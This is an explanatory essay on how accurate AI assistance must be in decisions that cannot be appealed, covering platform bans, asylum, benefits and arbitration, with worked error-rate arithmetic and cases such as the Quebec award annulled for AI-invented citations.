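# How reliable AI assistance must be when the decision cannot be appealed

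## What makes a decision final, and where AI comes in

A decision is final when the affected person cannot have it re-decided on its merits, either because the law gives no right to this or because no usable route exists. Most arbitral awards are final in this sense, as are some asylum refusals, many bans from online platforms, and many denials of benefits or health cover that people could challenge but don't. Governments, companies and arbitrators now make such decisions with AI assistance. Here, AI assistance means any AI output that feeds into the decision, from a search result to a fully automated outcome.

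A recent example is Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with her husband from Portugal on Facebook and Instagram, where they had nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta notified her that it had flagged her accounts for deletion because of fraud and deception, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. She appealed, and a week later an automated process turned her down. Meta would permanently delete all her information, and the reply read, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

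An appeal can correct mistakes in the first decision, whether a person or an AI tool made it. A tool that wrongly refuses one claim in fifty does less lasting damage if a tribunal later reverses most of those refusals than if nobody does. How reliable must AI assistance be when there is no appeal, and how much more reliable than when there is one?

### Three kinds of finality

Legal finality, where the law gives no appeal on the merits, is the easiest kind to recognise. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, can refuse an asylum or human rights claim and certify it as "clearly unfounded". Its staff guidance, *Certification of protection and human rights claims under section 94* (2023), confirms that the claimant no longer has a right of appeal against the refusal.

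Practical finality is harder to pin down, because an appeal exists but is too slow, costly or obscure to use. Talon Doak, a DJ in Calgary, told CTV News in *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts* that he appealed at once when Instagram disabled his business account. He expected an answer in a day or two and had none after about 130 days. Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's content decisions, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that users with disabled accounts often find the appeal mechanisms "opaque, impractical or unavailable". These users cannot turn to the board instead, because its charter gives it no power to take their complaints about lost accounts.

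A proper appeal puts the case before someone other than the first decision-maker. If an automated appeal runs the same software on the same evidence, it will tend to repeat the same mistake. CP24's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026) notes that Meta restored some accounts after the New York Times flagged them, so at least some of these decisions could be corrected. The users had lacked a way to get a person to review their cases, and few users can count on a newspaper to raise the matter for them.

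A decision is factually final when the harm happens before anyone hears the appeal. Removal to a dangerous country is the most serious example. International law forbids it under the principle of non-refoulement. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of AAA (Syria) and others)* (2023) explains that this principle bars returning asylum seekers, directly or indirectly, to a country where they would face persecution or a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment. If a tribunal finds in the person's favour six months after the flight, its ruling can't undo any harm they suffered on arrival.

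UK law allows some appeals only from abroad, which can weaken them. In 2017 the Supreme Court found that a person appealing from outside the country would normally need the chance to give oral evidence for the appeal to be fair and effective, and the government then had to arrange video links (Home Office, *Certification under section 94B*, 2023). People may also have less time for a last challenge. *UK Government plans to expel failed asylum seekers without notice* (Power, 2026) reports a proposal to end the notice period before removal for people who have already lost an appeal.

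The kinds of finality overlap (Hanson faced both a closed appeal process and the deletion of her data), but their remedies differ. An operator can fix practical finality by making the appeal work, which may be cheaper than making the AI more accurate. It can often fix factual finality by keeping the data, or delaying the removal, until someone has heard the appeal. When a decision is legally final, the operator can do neither unless it voluntarily offers a review, so everything depends on getting the first decision right.

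### An appeal on the merits and a review of procedure

Few public decisions are beyond all challenge, because a court can usually review them, but judicial review differs from an appeal. A tribunal hearing an appeal considers whether the decision was right and can replace it, while a judge in judicial review considers whether the public body reached the decision lawfully. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, in *Judicial review*, its guide for the public in England and Wales, warns that the court will not substitute the decision it thinks correct, and that the public body may be able to make the same decision again. A court can also overturn a decision as irrational, but the Institute for Government, a British think tank, calls this "a very high bar" and says that courts rarely grant review on that ground.

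A Canadian ruling of November 2026 makes the difference plain. A division of the Immigration and Refugee Board had stripped a man of refugee status over a conviction for harassment in Hungary. The case turned on whether harassment was a "serious" crime under the Refugee Convention, and the division settled the point by quoting a Federal Court judgment. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that the quotation appears in none of the court's rulings. The judge found that this undermined the decision and sent the case back. He did not rule that the man should keep his status, and the same division could take it away again on better authority. (AI was not at issue: the man's lawyer put the phantom quotation down to carelessness, and the board tells its members not to use AI in deciding cases.)

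A decision open only to judicial review is therefore still final for the purposes of reliability, because nobody outside the body that made it will decide the case afresh. Review does catch some errors, mainly those visible in the decision itself, but this protection varies. David Horton, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), doubts that a made-up citation alone would be enough to overturn an arbitral award in the United States. The error that got the Canadian decision overturned would probably go uncorrected there. A private company's ban is even harder to challenge this way, because judicial review applies to public bodies.

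### The rungs of AI assistance

AI can enter a decision at several points, which can be ranked by how much they leave for the person to do.

| Rung | What the AI produces | What the person still does | How an error reaches the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A selection of documents, rules or past cases | Reads them and decides | The document that mattered is missing |
| Summary | A short account of the file | Decides from the account, with or without opening the file | The account misstates or omits a fact |
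| Score | A number or category, such as a fraud risk | Weighs it, or applies a cut-off | The cut-off turns a poor estimate into a refusal |
| Draft | A reasoned decision or recommended award | Checks, edits and signs | The person tests the argument on the page and never builds the rival one |
| Automated decision | The outcome | Nothing before it takes effect | Directly |

The American Arbitration Association, a large provider of private dispute resolution, uses AI at the draft rung. Its AI Arbitrator tool assesses the evidence in low-value construction disputes and drafts a recommended award, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing a binding order. Hanson's rejected appeal belongs on the top rung.

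The case of Kémy Adé suggests that AI can pose a serious risk even on a low rung, where it only summarises. Adé, a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, applied for permanent residence in Canada, and the immigration department refused her in February 2026. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) reports that the refusal letter described her job as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. She had never done such work or claimed to. In the letter, the department disclosed that it had used generative AI in processing the application and that an officer had verified the generated content. According to the Toronto Star report quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, the letter also said that the department had not used AI to make or recommend the decision.

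Those assurances could all be sincere and the AI could still have settled the case. The officer had to judge whether the applicant's duties matched the experience she claimed. For someone who builds control panels and claims experience as a health researcher, the correct answer is no. An officer who reasons from that description without a single slip will refuse, and will be wrong. The person makes the decision, but whoever supplies the facts has already fixed which decision looks right, and the only protection is to go back to the file. (Adé's lawyer believes the software invented the duties. He had not seen what the officer saw, so a mix-up of some other kind remains possible.)

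Adé got her file reopened. She had a lawyer, and the false duties were visible in the letter. An omission is more dangerous. If the summary had left out her strongest piece of evidence, the letter would have read as an ordinary refusal for lack of proof, and neither she nor a reviewing court would have had much evidence of the error. Rules about AI tend to restrict its role in recommending or making decisions. The Canadian department's strategy is that AI tools neither refuse applications nor recommend refusal. A bill that the California Senate approved in January 2026 would forbid arbitrators to delegate decision-making to generative AI, but neither rule, as it stands, would prevent a bad summary.

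### Wrongful denials and wrongful grants

A decision can be wrong in two ways. A wrongful denial refuses or removes a claim, protection, payment or account that the decision-maker should have allowed, and a wrongful grant allows one that the decision-maker should have refused or removed. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes both at Meta. Many of the people who sent comments to the Board said Meta had banned them for child exploitation material they had never posted. Meta had also left up two posts with a bullseye over a journalist's face, and dealt with them only after she complained to employees she knew.

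A single accuracy figure counts wrongful denials and wrongful grants together. Two tools that each decide 1,000 claims and make 20 mistakes are both 98% accurate. But if one makes 18 wrongful denials and 2 wrongful grants, and the other the reverse, the first wrongly denies nine times as many honest claimants.

An AI tool can make fewer mistakes than human staff and still wrongly penalise more innocent users. Defending Meta's moderation, a spokesman said that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the accounts the New York Times asked about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff catch 400 violations, miss 60 and wrongly penalise 40 innocent users, making 100 mistakes in all. A tool that matched both of Meta's figures would catch 440 violations and miss 20. It would make 87 mistakes, so the other 67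 would be wrongful penalties, two-thirds more than under staff. If Meta counts only wrongful penalties as mistakes, innocent users are better off, but the statement reported by The Next Web does not make clear whether it does.

Appeals also correct wrongful denials more often than wrongful grants, because people who are wrongly denied know it and have every reason to complain, while those who benefit from a wrongful grant keep quiet. Removing the appeal therefore mostly leaves more wrongful denials uncorrected, which seems to me the main reason to set the two limits separately.

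There are exceptions. In arbitration, a wrongful grant to one party is a loss to the other, who would want to appeal. Governments can sometimes revisit a grant they regret, as Canada did in the harassment case eight years after giving the man protection. A stricter limit on wrongful denials also has a drawback if the operator meets it by approving more doubtful cases. On a platform, that can mean leaving more threats up.

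### Four settings

In arbitration, two parties agree to let a private arbitrator settle their dispute, and US courts can overturn the award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or exceeding the arbitrator's powers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) describes an early challenge to an award over the arbitrator's alleged use of AI. The evidence was thin, and the court dismissed the challenge on jurisdictional grounds without ruling on the AI claim.

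In asylum cases, officials decide whether a person would be in danger in their home country, and AI can summarise the evidence they rely on. Rights of appeal depend on the type of refusal. They are changing in the UK, where the *Immigration and Asylum Bill* provides for a new Independent Immigration Appeals Authority.

Platforms use automated systems to find rule-breaking and disable accounts, sometimes with no person involved. Any appeal usually goes back to the company that imposed the ban.

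Benefit agencies and health insurers decide whether someone qualifies for a payment or a treatment, and AI may score the claim or draft the refusal. People often have a full right of appeal, but few use it, so most denials stand.

### Accuracy, explanation and human oversight

Someone who sets the terms for an AI system in any of these settings can demand more accuracy, explanation and human oversight. Accuracy is the most direct demand, and it means setting an error limit for each kind of mistake and testing whether the system stays within it. Explanation means giving reasons specific enough for the affected person to spot a mistake, as Adé could when she read the list of duties. Its value depends on timing, because once a decision is final, the person may have nobody to send a correction to. Human oversight means that a person examines both the AI output and the underlying case before the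 decision takes effect.

There is a precedent for requiring extra checks where no appeal exists. When the UK Parliament created the power to certify asylum claims as clearly unfounded in 2002, the government promised that two specially trained officials would look at every such case. A later government told Parliament that the second check was delaying claims "which are bound to fail". The delay is a real drawback, but the argument assumes that the first official has correctly identified the hopeless claims, which is what the second official is there to check.

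A different objection is that people make mistakes too. If the requirement is so strict that no AI tool can meet it, the decisions stay with unaided staff, whose errors will also go uncorrected. This is a good reason to measure staff and AI on the same cases before choosing between them, but a weaker reason to accept a tool that only matches the staff, since their error rate may have been tolerable only because appeals could correct their mistakes.

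## How to measure the errors an appeal would have corrected

We can find out how accurate a system must be without appeals by first counting the mistakes that remain after appeals in a system that has them. Three numbers give a first estimate of that count. The first-decision error rate, *e*, is the share of decisions that are wrong when first made. People appeal a share *a* of those wrong decisions, and the appeal body corrects a share *c* of the wrong decisions that reach it.

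The share of all decisions that are both wrong and appealed is *e* × *a*, and the share that the appeal then puts right is *e* × *a* × *c*. Subtracting the corrected decisions from the wrong ones gives the remaining error:

remaining error = *e* − *eac* = *e*(1 − *ac*)

The product *ac* is the correction rate, as long as appeals are the only way that mistakes get put right.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benefits agency denies 1,000 claims and 100 of the denials are wrong, so *e* is 10%. Of the 100 people wrongly denied, 40 appeal (*a* = 0.4), and a tribunal finds for 30 of them (*c* = 0.75). The correction rate is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, and 70 people wrongly go without their money. If the agency abolished the appeal, it would have to make only 70 wrongful denials in the first place to do as well. It must err in 7% of denials, not 10%. (These are shares of denials. An agency that approves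 most claims would get much lower figures if it divided by all claims, so the two should not be compared.)

### How much the correction rate matters

The table keeps *e* at 10% and varies the correction rate.

| Correction rate (*ac*) | Wrongful denials left per 1,000 denials | Error rate needed without an appeal | Reduction in first-decision errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 98.5 | 9.85% | 1.5% |
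| 0.3 | 70 | 7% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 40 | 4% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1% | 90% |

The top row shows the result if only 2 of the 100 people appeal and the tribunal is as good as before. The decisions were already practically final, so abolishing the appeal barely raises the required reliability. But even with the appeal, 98 or 99 people stay wrongly denied. The formula gives the error rate at which a system without appeals matches the old one, and the old one may have been unacceptable.

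In the bottom row, the no-appeal system must make a tenth as many mistakes. Few appeal systems are likely to require this, because at least nine in ten wronged people would have to appeal, and the tribunal would have to correct at least nine in ten of their cases. Both rates must be that high because *ac* can't be larger than either *a* or *c*. By contrast, *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, from the US health policy organisation KFF, reports external appeals in only 4% of the cases where an insurer had upheld its own denial, though some of those denials were presumably right.

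Errors in estimating *ac* also matter more when *ac* is high. Raising *ac* from 0.9 to 0.95 halves the permitted error rate, from 1% to 0.5%, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.15 lowers the rate from 9% to 8.5%, which an operator might barely notice.

### Appeals that overturn correct decisions

So far the tribunal has only corrected mistakes, but it can make them too. Let *b* be the share of correct denials that people appeal, and *f* the share of those that the tribunal wrongly overturns. The total error after appeals is then:

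*e*(1 − *ac*) + (1 − *e*)*bf*

The first term is the number of wrongful denials that remain after appeals, and the second is the number of wrongful grants that appeals create. In the invented case, suppose that 90 of the 900 people correctly denied also appeal and 9 of them win.

| | Wrong denials | Correct denials | All denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Appealed | 40 | 90 | 130 |
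| Overturned | 30 | 9 | 39 |
| Left standing | 70 | 891 | 961 |

There are now 70 wrongful denials and 9 wrongful grants, or 79 mistakes in total. The limit on wrongful denials for a no-appeal system is still 7%. An operator that added the two kinds together could argue for a limit of 7.9%, since its system avoids the 9 wrongful grants, but that limit would allow it to deny nine more people who deserved the money.

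An appeal reduces the total number of mistakes only if *eac* is larger than (1 − *e*)*bf*, a condition that is harder to meet as first decisions improve. If the agency wrongly denied only 10 claims in 1,000, the same tribunal would correct 3 of those denials and wrongly overturn about 10 correct ones, raising the total from 10 mistakes to about 17. The appeal would still be worth having if a wrongful denial did more than about three times as much harm as a wrongful grant. That seems easy to accept in asylum cases, but less so in disputes over small payments.

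### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

An operator's appeal records usually contain only the right-hand column of that table. They show 1,000 denials, 130 appeals and 39 reversals, which is a reversal rate of 30% of appeals, but the true error rate is 10%.

The same totals would fit very different systems, and nobody could tell from the appeal records which system produced them. Only 39 denials might have been wrong, with every one of those people appealing and winning, so that no wrongful denials remain. Or 300 might have been wrong, with 45 of those people appealing and 35 winning. If 4 people also won who should have lost, there would again be 39 successful appeals, but 265 wrongful denials would remain.

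The choice of denominator came up in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a US Supreme Court case about ending disability benefits without a prior hearing. The two sides offered reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, according to the ruling reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976). The high figure was a share of only the cases appealed beyond an initial reconsideration. The low figure was a share of all denials, but it excluded reversals made at reconsideration. Including them raised the rate to 12.2%, which the Court treated as the overall error rate. That rate still omits people who were wrongly cut off and never appealed.

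The Court had a better reason to distrust the figures. Claimants could send in new evidence at any stage, and about 30% to 40% of appealed cases involved a fresh medical examination. A tribunal might therefore reverse a denial that had been right on the file the agency held. Whether that denial counts as an error depends on whether it is judged against the file or the facts. For a final decision the facts are the better standard, because there is no appeal at which the missing evidence could be submitted. Better AI can't prevent these errors, since a tool that reads an incomplete file perfectly will still deny the claim. The only remedy is to complete the file before deciding.

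Some appeals also succeed by luck. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could appeal against the school they were assigned, and some appeals succeeded at random. Under one assignment method, appeals could succeed only by chance, and 16% did. Under another, which often gave participants valid claims, 46% succeeded. It would be wrong to treat the 16% as an error rate, because the first method made no errors that an appeal could correct.

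### Who appeals

The link between appeals and errors depends on who appeals. Shavell argued in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) that appeals let society use what the parties know about mistakes. The appeal court sits only when someone brings a case, so appeals can be cheaper than improving every first decision.

The model assumes that people who were wrongly denied expect more from an appeal than people who were correctly denied. Suppose a claim is worth $4,000. Someone wrongly denied has a 75% chance of winning an appeal, worth $3,000 on average, while someone correctly denied has a 10% chance, worth $400. If appealing costs $1,000, only the wrongly denied person will appeal. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) explains that the state can restore this sorting by charging a fee when appeals are so cheap that everyone brings one, or by paying a subsidy when they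 are so expensive that nobody does. With perfect sorting, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, and an agency could calculate its error rate directly from the number of appeals.

Schwartz (1995) objected in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* that appeals stop sorting wrong decisions from correct ones if judges reason about who appeals. When only wronged people appeal, a judge can infer from the appeal itself that the decision was wrong. But if judges reversed on that basis, everyone would appeal. Shavell answered that the rules should stop judges from using the inference, and that law teachers he consulted thought it would be unseemly for a judge to cite it.

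In practice, the model works only if people know whether they have been wronged and face similar costs and stakes. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) cites reports of US states that used algorithms and failed to tell people that a decision had been made, to explain it adequately or to say how to appeal. People in that position can't sort themselves by whether they were wronged. Unequal stakes are a problem even when people are well informed. A correctly denied person with $40,000 at stake and a 10% chance of winning expects $4,000 from an appeal. That is more than the wronged person with the $4,000 claim expects, so no single fee would keep out the first person and let in the second.

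Shavell's cost argument may also be weaker for AI. Improving judges' first decisions takes extra resources in every case, whereas an operator can sometimes improve thousands of decisions by fixing one software fault.

Aziz Huq, a law professor, doubts that the decisions people appeal are the wrong ones. His *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) examined the proposed right to have a person decide instead of a machine. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he argues against individual appeals, using the example of predicted exam grades. Wealthier families are better able to appeal, whether or not the prediction was wrong. If parents persuade a fallible reviewer to raise a low grade that was correct, the appeal adds an error. Nobody appeals against a grade that is too high, so any initial bias towards wealthy schools stays in place. Huq prefers mandatory audits of the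 whole tool.

This argument assumes that money and know-how predict whether someone appeals better than being wronged does, and that reviewers are easily led into error. Huq bases the second assumption on research, going back to the 1950s, in which adding human review to a simple statistical tool tended to produce more mistakes. But in one of his own cases, people roughly halved the error rate, though it remained very high. Michigan's MiDAS software wrongly flagged unemployment claims as fraudulent about 85% of the time, while staff working with the system were wrong about 44% of the time.

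Property tax appeals in Cook County, Illinois, support part of what Huq says. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) found that owners appealed about 13% of assessments. When one home was assessed at about 2.7 times the value of another, its owner was 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal, and an appeal was 23 points more likely to succeed. Owners in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents were less likely to appeal, although those who did won somewhat larger reductions. Liu could not observe which of the unappealed assessments were too high, so *a* cannot be calculated for either group from these results.

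However, the appeals did not make the overall result less fair. Chicago had long overvalued cheaper homes relative to expensive ones, and individual appeals barely changed this systematic bias in either direction. Liu's measure of the bias in 2020 was −0.430 before appeals and −0.433 after. When a new valuation model removed about half the bias, appeals did not undo that improvement.

Unequal access to appeals still changes how accurate a no-appeal system must be. Suppose the earlier 100 wrongful denials are split equally between better-off and poorer claimants, with 500 denials in each group. If 35 of the 50 wrongly denied better-off claimants appeal and 26 win, 24 wrongful denials remain in that group. If 5 of the 50 wrongly denied poorer claimants appeal and 4 win, 46 remain. A no-appeal system that wrongly denied 35 people in each group would match the old total of 70, but with 11 fewer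 wrongful denials among poorer claimants and 11 more among better-off ones. To leave neither group worse off, the agency would have to keep wrongful denials among better-off claimants to 24 in 500, or 4.8%.

### What the formula omits

The formula treats *e* as fixed, but the prospect of an appeal can change it. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, modelled a decision-maker who would like to depart from the correct decision and knows that a large departure will provoke an appeal. In the basic model, the decision-maker departs as far as possible without making an appeal worth its cost, so nobody appeals. Random monitoring could have a similar effect, but the checks would cost money.

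When *a* is near zero, people may be unable to appeal, or the threat of an appeal may already have prevented the worst decisions. Abolishing appeals would do little harm in the first case but considerable harm in the second, even though the appeal count would be the same in both. Where only the claimant can appeal, as with US disability benefits, Shavell notes that the threat deters only wrongful decisions against the claimant. Removing it is therefore more likely to add wrongful denials than wrongful grants.

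Professional tennis offers a rare chance to measure these errors, because cameras record where the ball landed whether or not a player challenges the call. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares officials' calls before and after players gained the right to challenge them using the Hawk-Eye camera system. Among balls landing within 100 mm of the line, officials got 13.89 calls in 100 wrong without challenges. With challenges, they got 12.46 wrong before any were corrected. Challenges corrected 33.8% of the mistaken "in" calls and 21.6% of the mistaken "out" calls, which left 9.02 errors per 100.

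Applying those correction rates to the officials' earlier mistakes would have predicted 10.20 remaining errors. The formula was sound, but the value of *e* came from the wrong conditions. After adjusting for differences between matches, first calls improved by 1.1 percentage points, which could be chance. There is clearer evidence that the kind of error changed. For balls within 20 mm of the line, mistaken "in" calls became more common and mistaken "out" calls less common. Almog and colleagues suggest that officials were avoiding the mistake that is more awkward to reverse, since an overturned "out" call can lead to an argument about replaying the point.

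The company that sells an AI tool and the official who signs the decision might take more care when someone could appeal, although that possibility does not affect how the tool itself works. An operator that tests a tool while appeals exist should therefore expect some of that care to fade if appeals are removed. The operator would also lose the free examples of the tool's mistakes that successful appeals provide, which staff can use to correct it.

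A ruling can also settle a point of law. If a tribunal decides that an agency has misread an eligibility rule, the formula counts one corrected denial, but the ruling may prevent hundreds more. Without an appeal, a tool can keep applying the same misreading to everyone, and the agency may never learn of the mistake.

People also value a hearing for its own sake. The Supreme Court in *Mathews* described due process as the chance to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner", although it decided that a full hearing could wait until after the disability payments stopped. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites research finding that much of a procedure's value comes from the voice and recourse it gives the person affected. It points out that a bias audit offers nobody an individual re-review. This is a weakness in Huq's preference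 for audits, because a person who was wrongly denied still has nobody to tell, even though an audit may find more errors than appeals do.

### Estimating *a* and *c*

Appeal records alone can't supply *a* or *c*, because both depend on knowing which decisions were wrong, including those that nobody appealed. An operator needs a random audit, in which independent reviewers decide a sample of denials again, gathering missing facts where necessary. For each sampled case, the operator should record whether the person appealed, how any appeal ended, whether anyone corrected the decision in some other way, and enough about the claimant to compare groups.

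The US government already does this for unemployment benefits. Under the programme described in the Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, each state investigates 150 denials a year of each of three types. The department calculates the share improperly denied, and then an adjusted share that leaves out denials already corrected by the agency or on appeal. Dividing the adjusted share by the unadjusted one gives 1 − *ac*, with corrections by the agency counted too. The audits find plenty of errors to track. *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023), by the US workers' rights group NELP, gives national improper denial rates for 2020 of about 10% to 18%, depending on the type of denial. The adjusted share can overstate the remaining error because it leaves out corrections from appeals decided after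 the investigators close the case.

Samples of this size give only rough estimates. If an agency audits 450 denials and finds 45 wrong, and people appealed 18 of those 45, its estimate of *a* is 40%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 26% to 54%.

An operator that has audited *e* but can't estimate *a* and *c* separately can subtract reversals, as a share of all denials, from *e*. In the invented case, this shortcut gives 10% − 3.9% = 6.1%. That is stricter than the correct answer of 7% because the shortcut treats all 39 reversals as corrections, when 9 were mistakes. If the audit is accurate and the operator also counts corrections made outside the appeal process, the shortcut never sets too lenient a limit on wrongful denials.

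Where no appeal has ever existed, *a* and *c* can't be measured, and the best available substitute is data from a similar system that has appeals. The operator should take a range from that system and work out the requirement at both ends. If *e* is 10%, a correction rate of 0.2 gives a maximum error rate of 8%, and a correction rate of 0.6 gives 4%. If the harm can't be undone, the operator should use 4% until it has better evidence. Treating an unknown correction rate as zero gives the most lenient requirement possible and would reward an operator for never having checked. If *e* is also unknown, appeal data can't replace it, and the operator has to do the audit before the system makes any final decisions.

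## Arbitration: awards that courts rarely reopen

In arbitration the correction rate is close to zero by design, because the parties want the first decision to end their dispute.

### Why an award is final

Section 10 of the US Federal Arbitration Act lets a court set aside an award if a party obtained it by corruption or fraud, if the arbitrator was plainly biased or corrupt, if the arbitrator committed misconduct such as refusing to hear relevant evidence, or if the arbitrator exceeded the powers the parties had granted. An ordinary mistake about the law or the facts is not one of these four grounds.

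Parties can't add court review for legal error by contract, either. Hall Street Associates and its tenant Mattel had agreed that a court could overturn their arbitrator's award for legal error, but in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) the Supreme Court held that a contract cannot widen the Act's grounds for overturning an award. Parties can still agree to an appeal before other arbitrators, and the American Arbitration Association (AAA) has offered optional rules for such appeals since 2013.

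In England, by contrast, section 69 of the Arbitration Act 1996 allows an appeal on a point of law, but not on errors of fact, unless the parties have excluded it. The appeal usually needs the court's permission. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* notes that the parties have excluded such appeals in most international commercial arbitrations in London. Those parties can then challenge an award mainly under section 68, which covers a serious irregularity causing substantial injustice. The losing party must show that the tribunal might well have decided differently without the irregularity.

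Section 73 limits challenges further, because a party who takes part without objecting loses the right to complain about an irregularity they could have discovered with reasonable diligence. Checking a citation takes minutes, so Mayer Brown sees a real risk that a party who misses an opponent's invented authority during the case will be unable to raise it afterwards. The bar cannot apply if the arbitrator first introduces the invented authority in the award, because by then it is too late to object.

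All this applies to human arbitrators too, so the comparison differs from the one in the previous section. An agency that abolishes an appeal has to make up for the corrections it removes. Parties to an arbitration never had those corrections, so an AI-assisted arbitrator who errs as often as an unaided one leaves them with no more uncorrected errors. The lack of an appeal is therefore not in itself a reason to require AI-assisted arbitrators to be more accurate than unaided ones. But someone has to show that they are as accurate, and the argument only covers parties who would otherwise have arbitrated rather than gone to court.

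### The AAA's AI arbitrator, step by step

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI Arbitrator for use in November 2025. At launch, it was available only for two-party construction disputes decided from documents, without a hearing (AAA-ICDR, 2025).

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) require both parties to opt in. The parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and issues as the award. The claimant pays $2,500, which covers the arbitrator's pay and the association's fees. If the respondent refuses to opt in, the claimant gets the money back, and a case that already belonged with the association moves to its ordinary process.

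Each side then files its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties check the summaries and correct any mistakes. It then produces a timeline and an overview of the case, which the parties can comment on. They do not see the next steps, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page. The AI summarises the key issues for the human arbitrator to edit, analyses them, takes the arbitrator's feedback and drafts an award. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing.

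Letting the parties correct the summary is a safeguard that would probably have caught the false job duties in Kémy Adé's immigration case, because she would have seen them before anyone relied on them. But the parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so they can't spot a mistake in the reasoning until they read the signed version (a later section considers whether they should see the draft). By then the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical or calculation errors, and only if a party asks within ten business days.

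The AI selects the arbitrator from the association's roster, and the award is due five business days after the parties' deadline for comments. That may be enough time for a small dispute decided on documents, but the short deadline and low fee make it less likely that the arbitrator will work through the exhibits independently before reading the draft.

As of March 2026 the tool had not produced its first award, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both sides have to agree to use it. In May it was still limited to construction disputes, with other types of case expected later in the year. The rules in force since February already cover any two-party dispute on the association's platform, so they would not need rewriting.

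### Savings figures without an accuracy figure

The AAA advertises decisions 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper than in comparable cases. Its website attributes similar figures to "early results", but Law360 (2025) had reported nearly the same numbers that December as expected savings, and three months later there was still no award. The website does not give the number of finished cases behind its figures.

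AAA-ICDR's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a set of slides for the United Nations trade law body UNCITRAL, states that staff evaluated the tool's accuracy against completed cases before launch and that the benchmark is human parity, not "theoretical perfection". The slides, the launch announcement and the product page do not give an accuracy score.

Parity is a reasonable benchmark for the reason given above, but agreement with past awards is a poor way to measure it. Suppose arbitrators picked the wrong winner in 10 of 100 completed cases. A tool that picked the right winner every time would agree with only 90 of those awards, so it would score lower than a tool that reproduced all 100, mistakes included.

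The AAA trained its tool on its own construction awards, about 1,400 by Law360's count and more than 1,500 by AAA-ICDR's, so the tool may well have learned some of their mistakes. Because the parties could not appeal those awards on the merits, no later ruling identifies the wrong ones. To find them, other arbitrators would have to decide a sample of the cases again from the same files, without seeing the original awards.

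### ARIHQ: an award annulled for invented authorities

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (April 2026), the Quebec Superior Court in Montreal annulled an award because of its AI-generated content. Mayer Brown believes this is the first publicly reported case of its kind.

Osman, a company that provides residential care for adults, claimed about C$1.2 million from a Montreal health authority for a period when it had beds available but received no pay. A national agreement between the health ministry and ARIHQ, the care providers' association, required written notice of any disagreement within 90 days. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, and ARIHQ sent its notice in August 2024. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard the parties for half a day in July 2025 and the following month dismissed the claim as too late.

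Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the award was contrary to public policy because Quebec's Civil Code forbids parties to agree on a limitation period other than the legal one, here three years. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument. He held that any misreading of the Code by the arbitrator would be an error of law, which is not a ground for annulment even when the rule is one of public policy. The court can ask only whether the result itself is irreconcilable with fundamental principles. He also distinguished a limitation period from a duty to give notice before a right to sue arises. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a 120-day notice clause against the same objection.

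The second ground succeeded. Jeanniot had supported his reasoning with an article by the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. Nobody could find the article. The three decisions did not exist, and their reference numbers led to unrelated cases. Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the arbitral award did not exist either. The closest real decision concerned a 30-day limit set by the Labour Code, but Jeanniot had cited his source for a limit set by contract.

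He based his own reasoning only on these authorities. Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority to an AI tool and failed to review what it produced. The health authority objected that there was no expert evidence of AI use, but Sheehan did not think any was needed.

No statute listed the use of AI as a ground for annulment, so Sheehan relied on the rule that an arbitrator must follow the agreed procedure. The parties had chosen their arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to that person's decision. He added that writing the reasons is part of deciding, because a judge often discovers that a first impression is wrong only when trying to justify it. An arbitrator may use research assistants, and a reliable AI tool is not improper in itself, but the arbitrator must keep control of the reasoning. Sheehan also accepted that an award with false references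 could stand if AI played a minor part or the point was less important. He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

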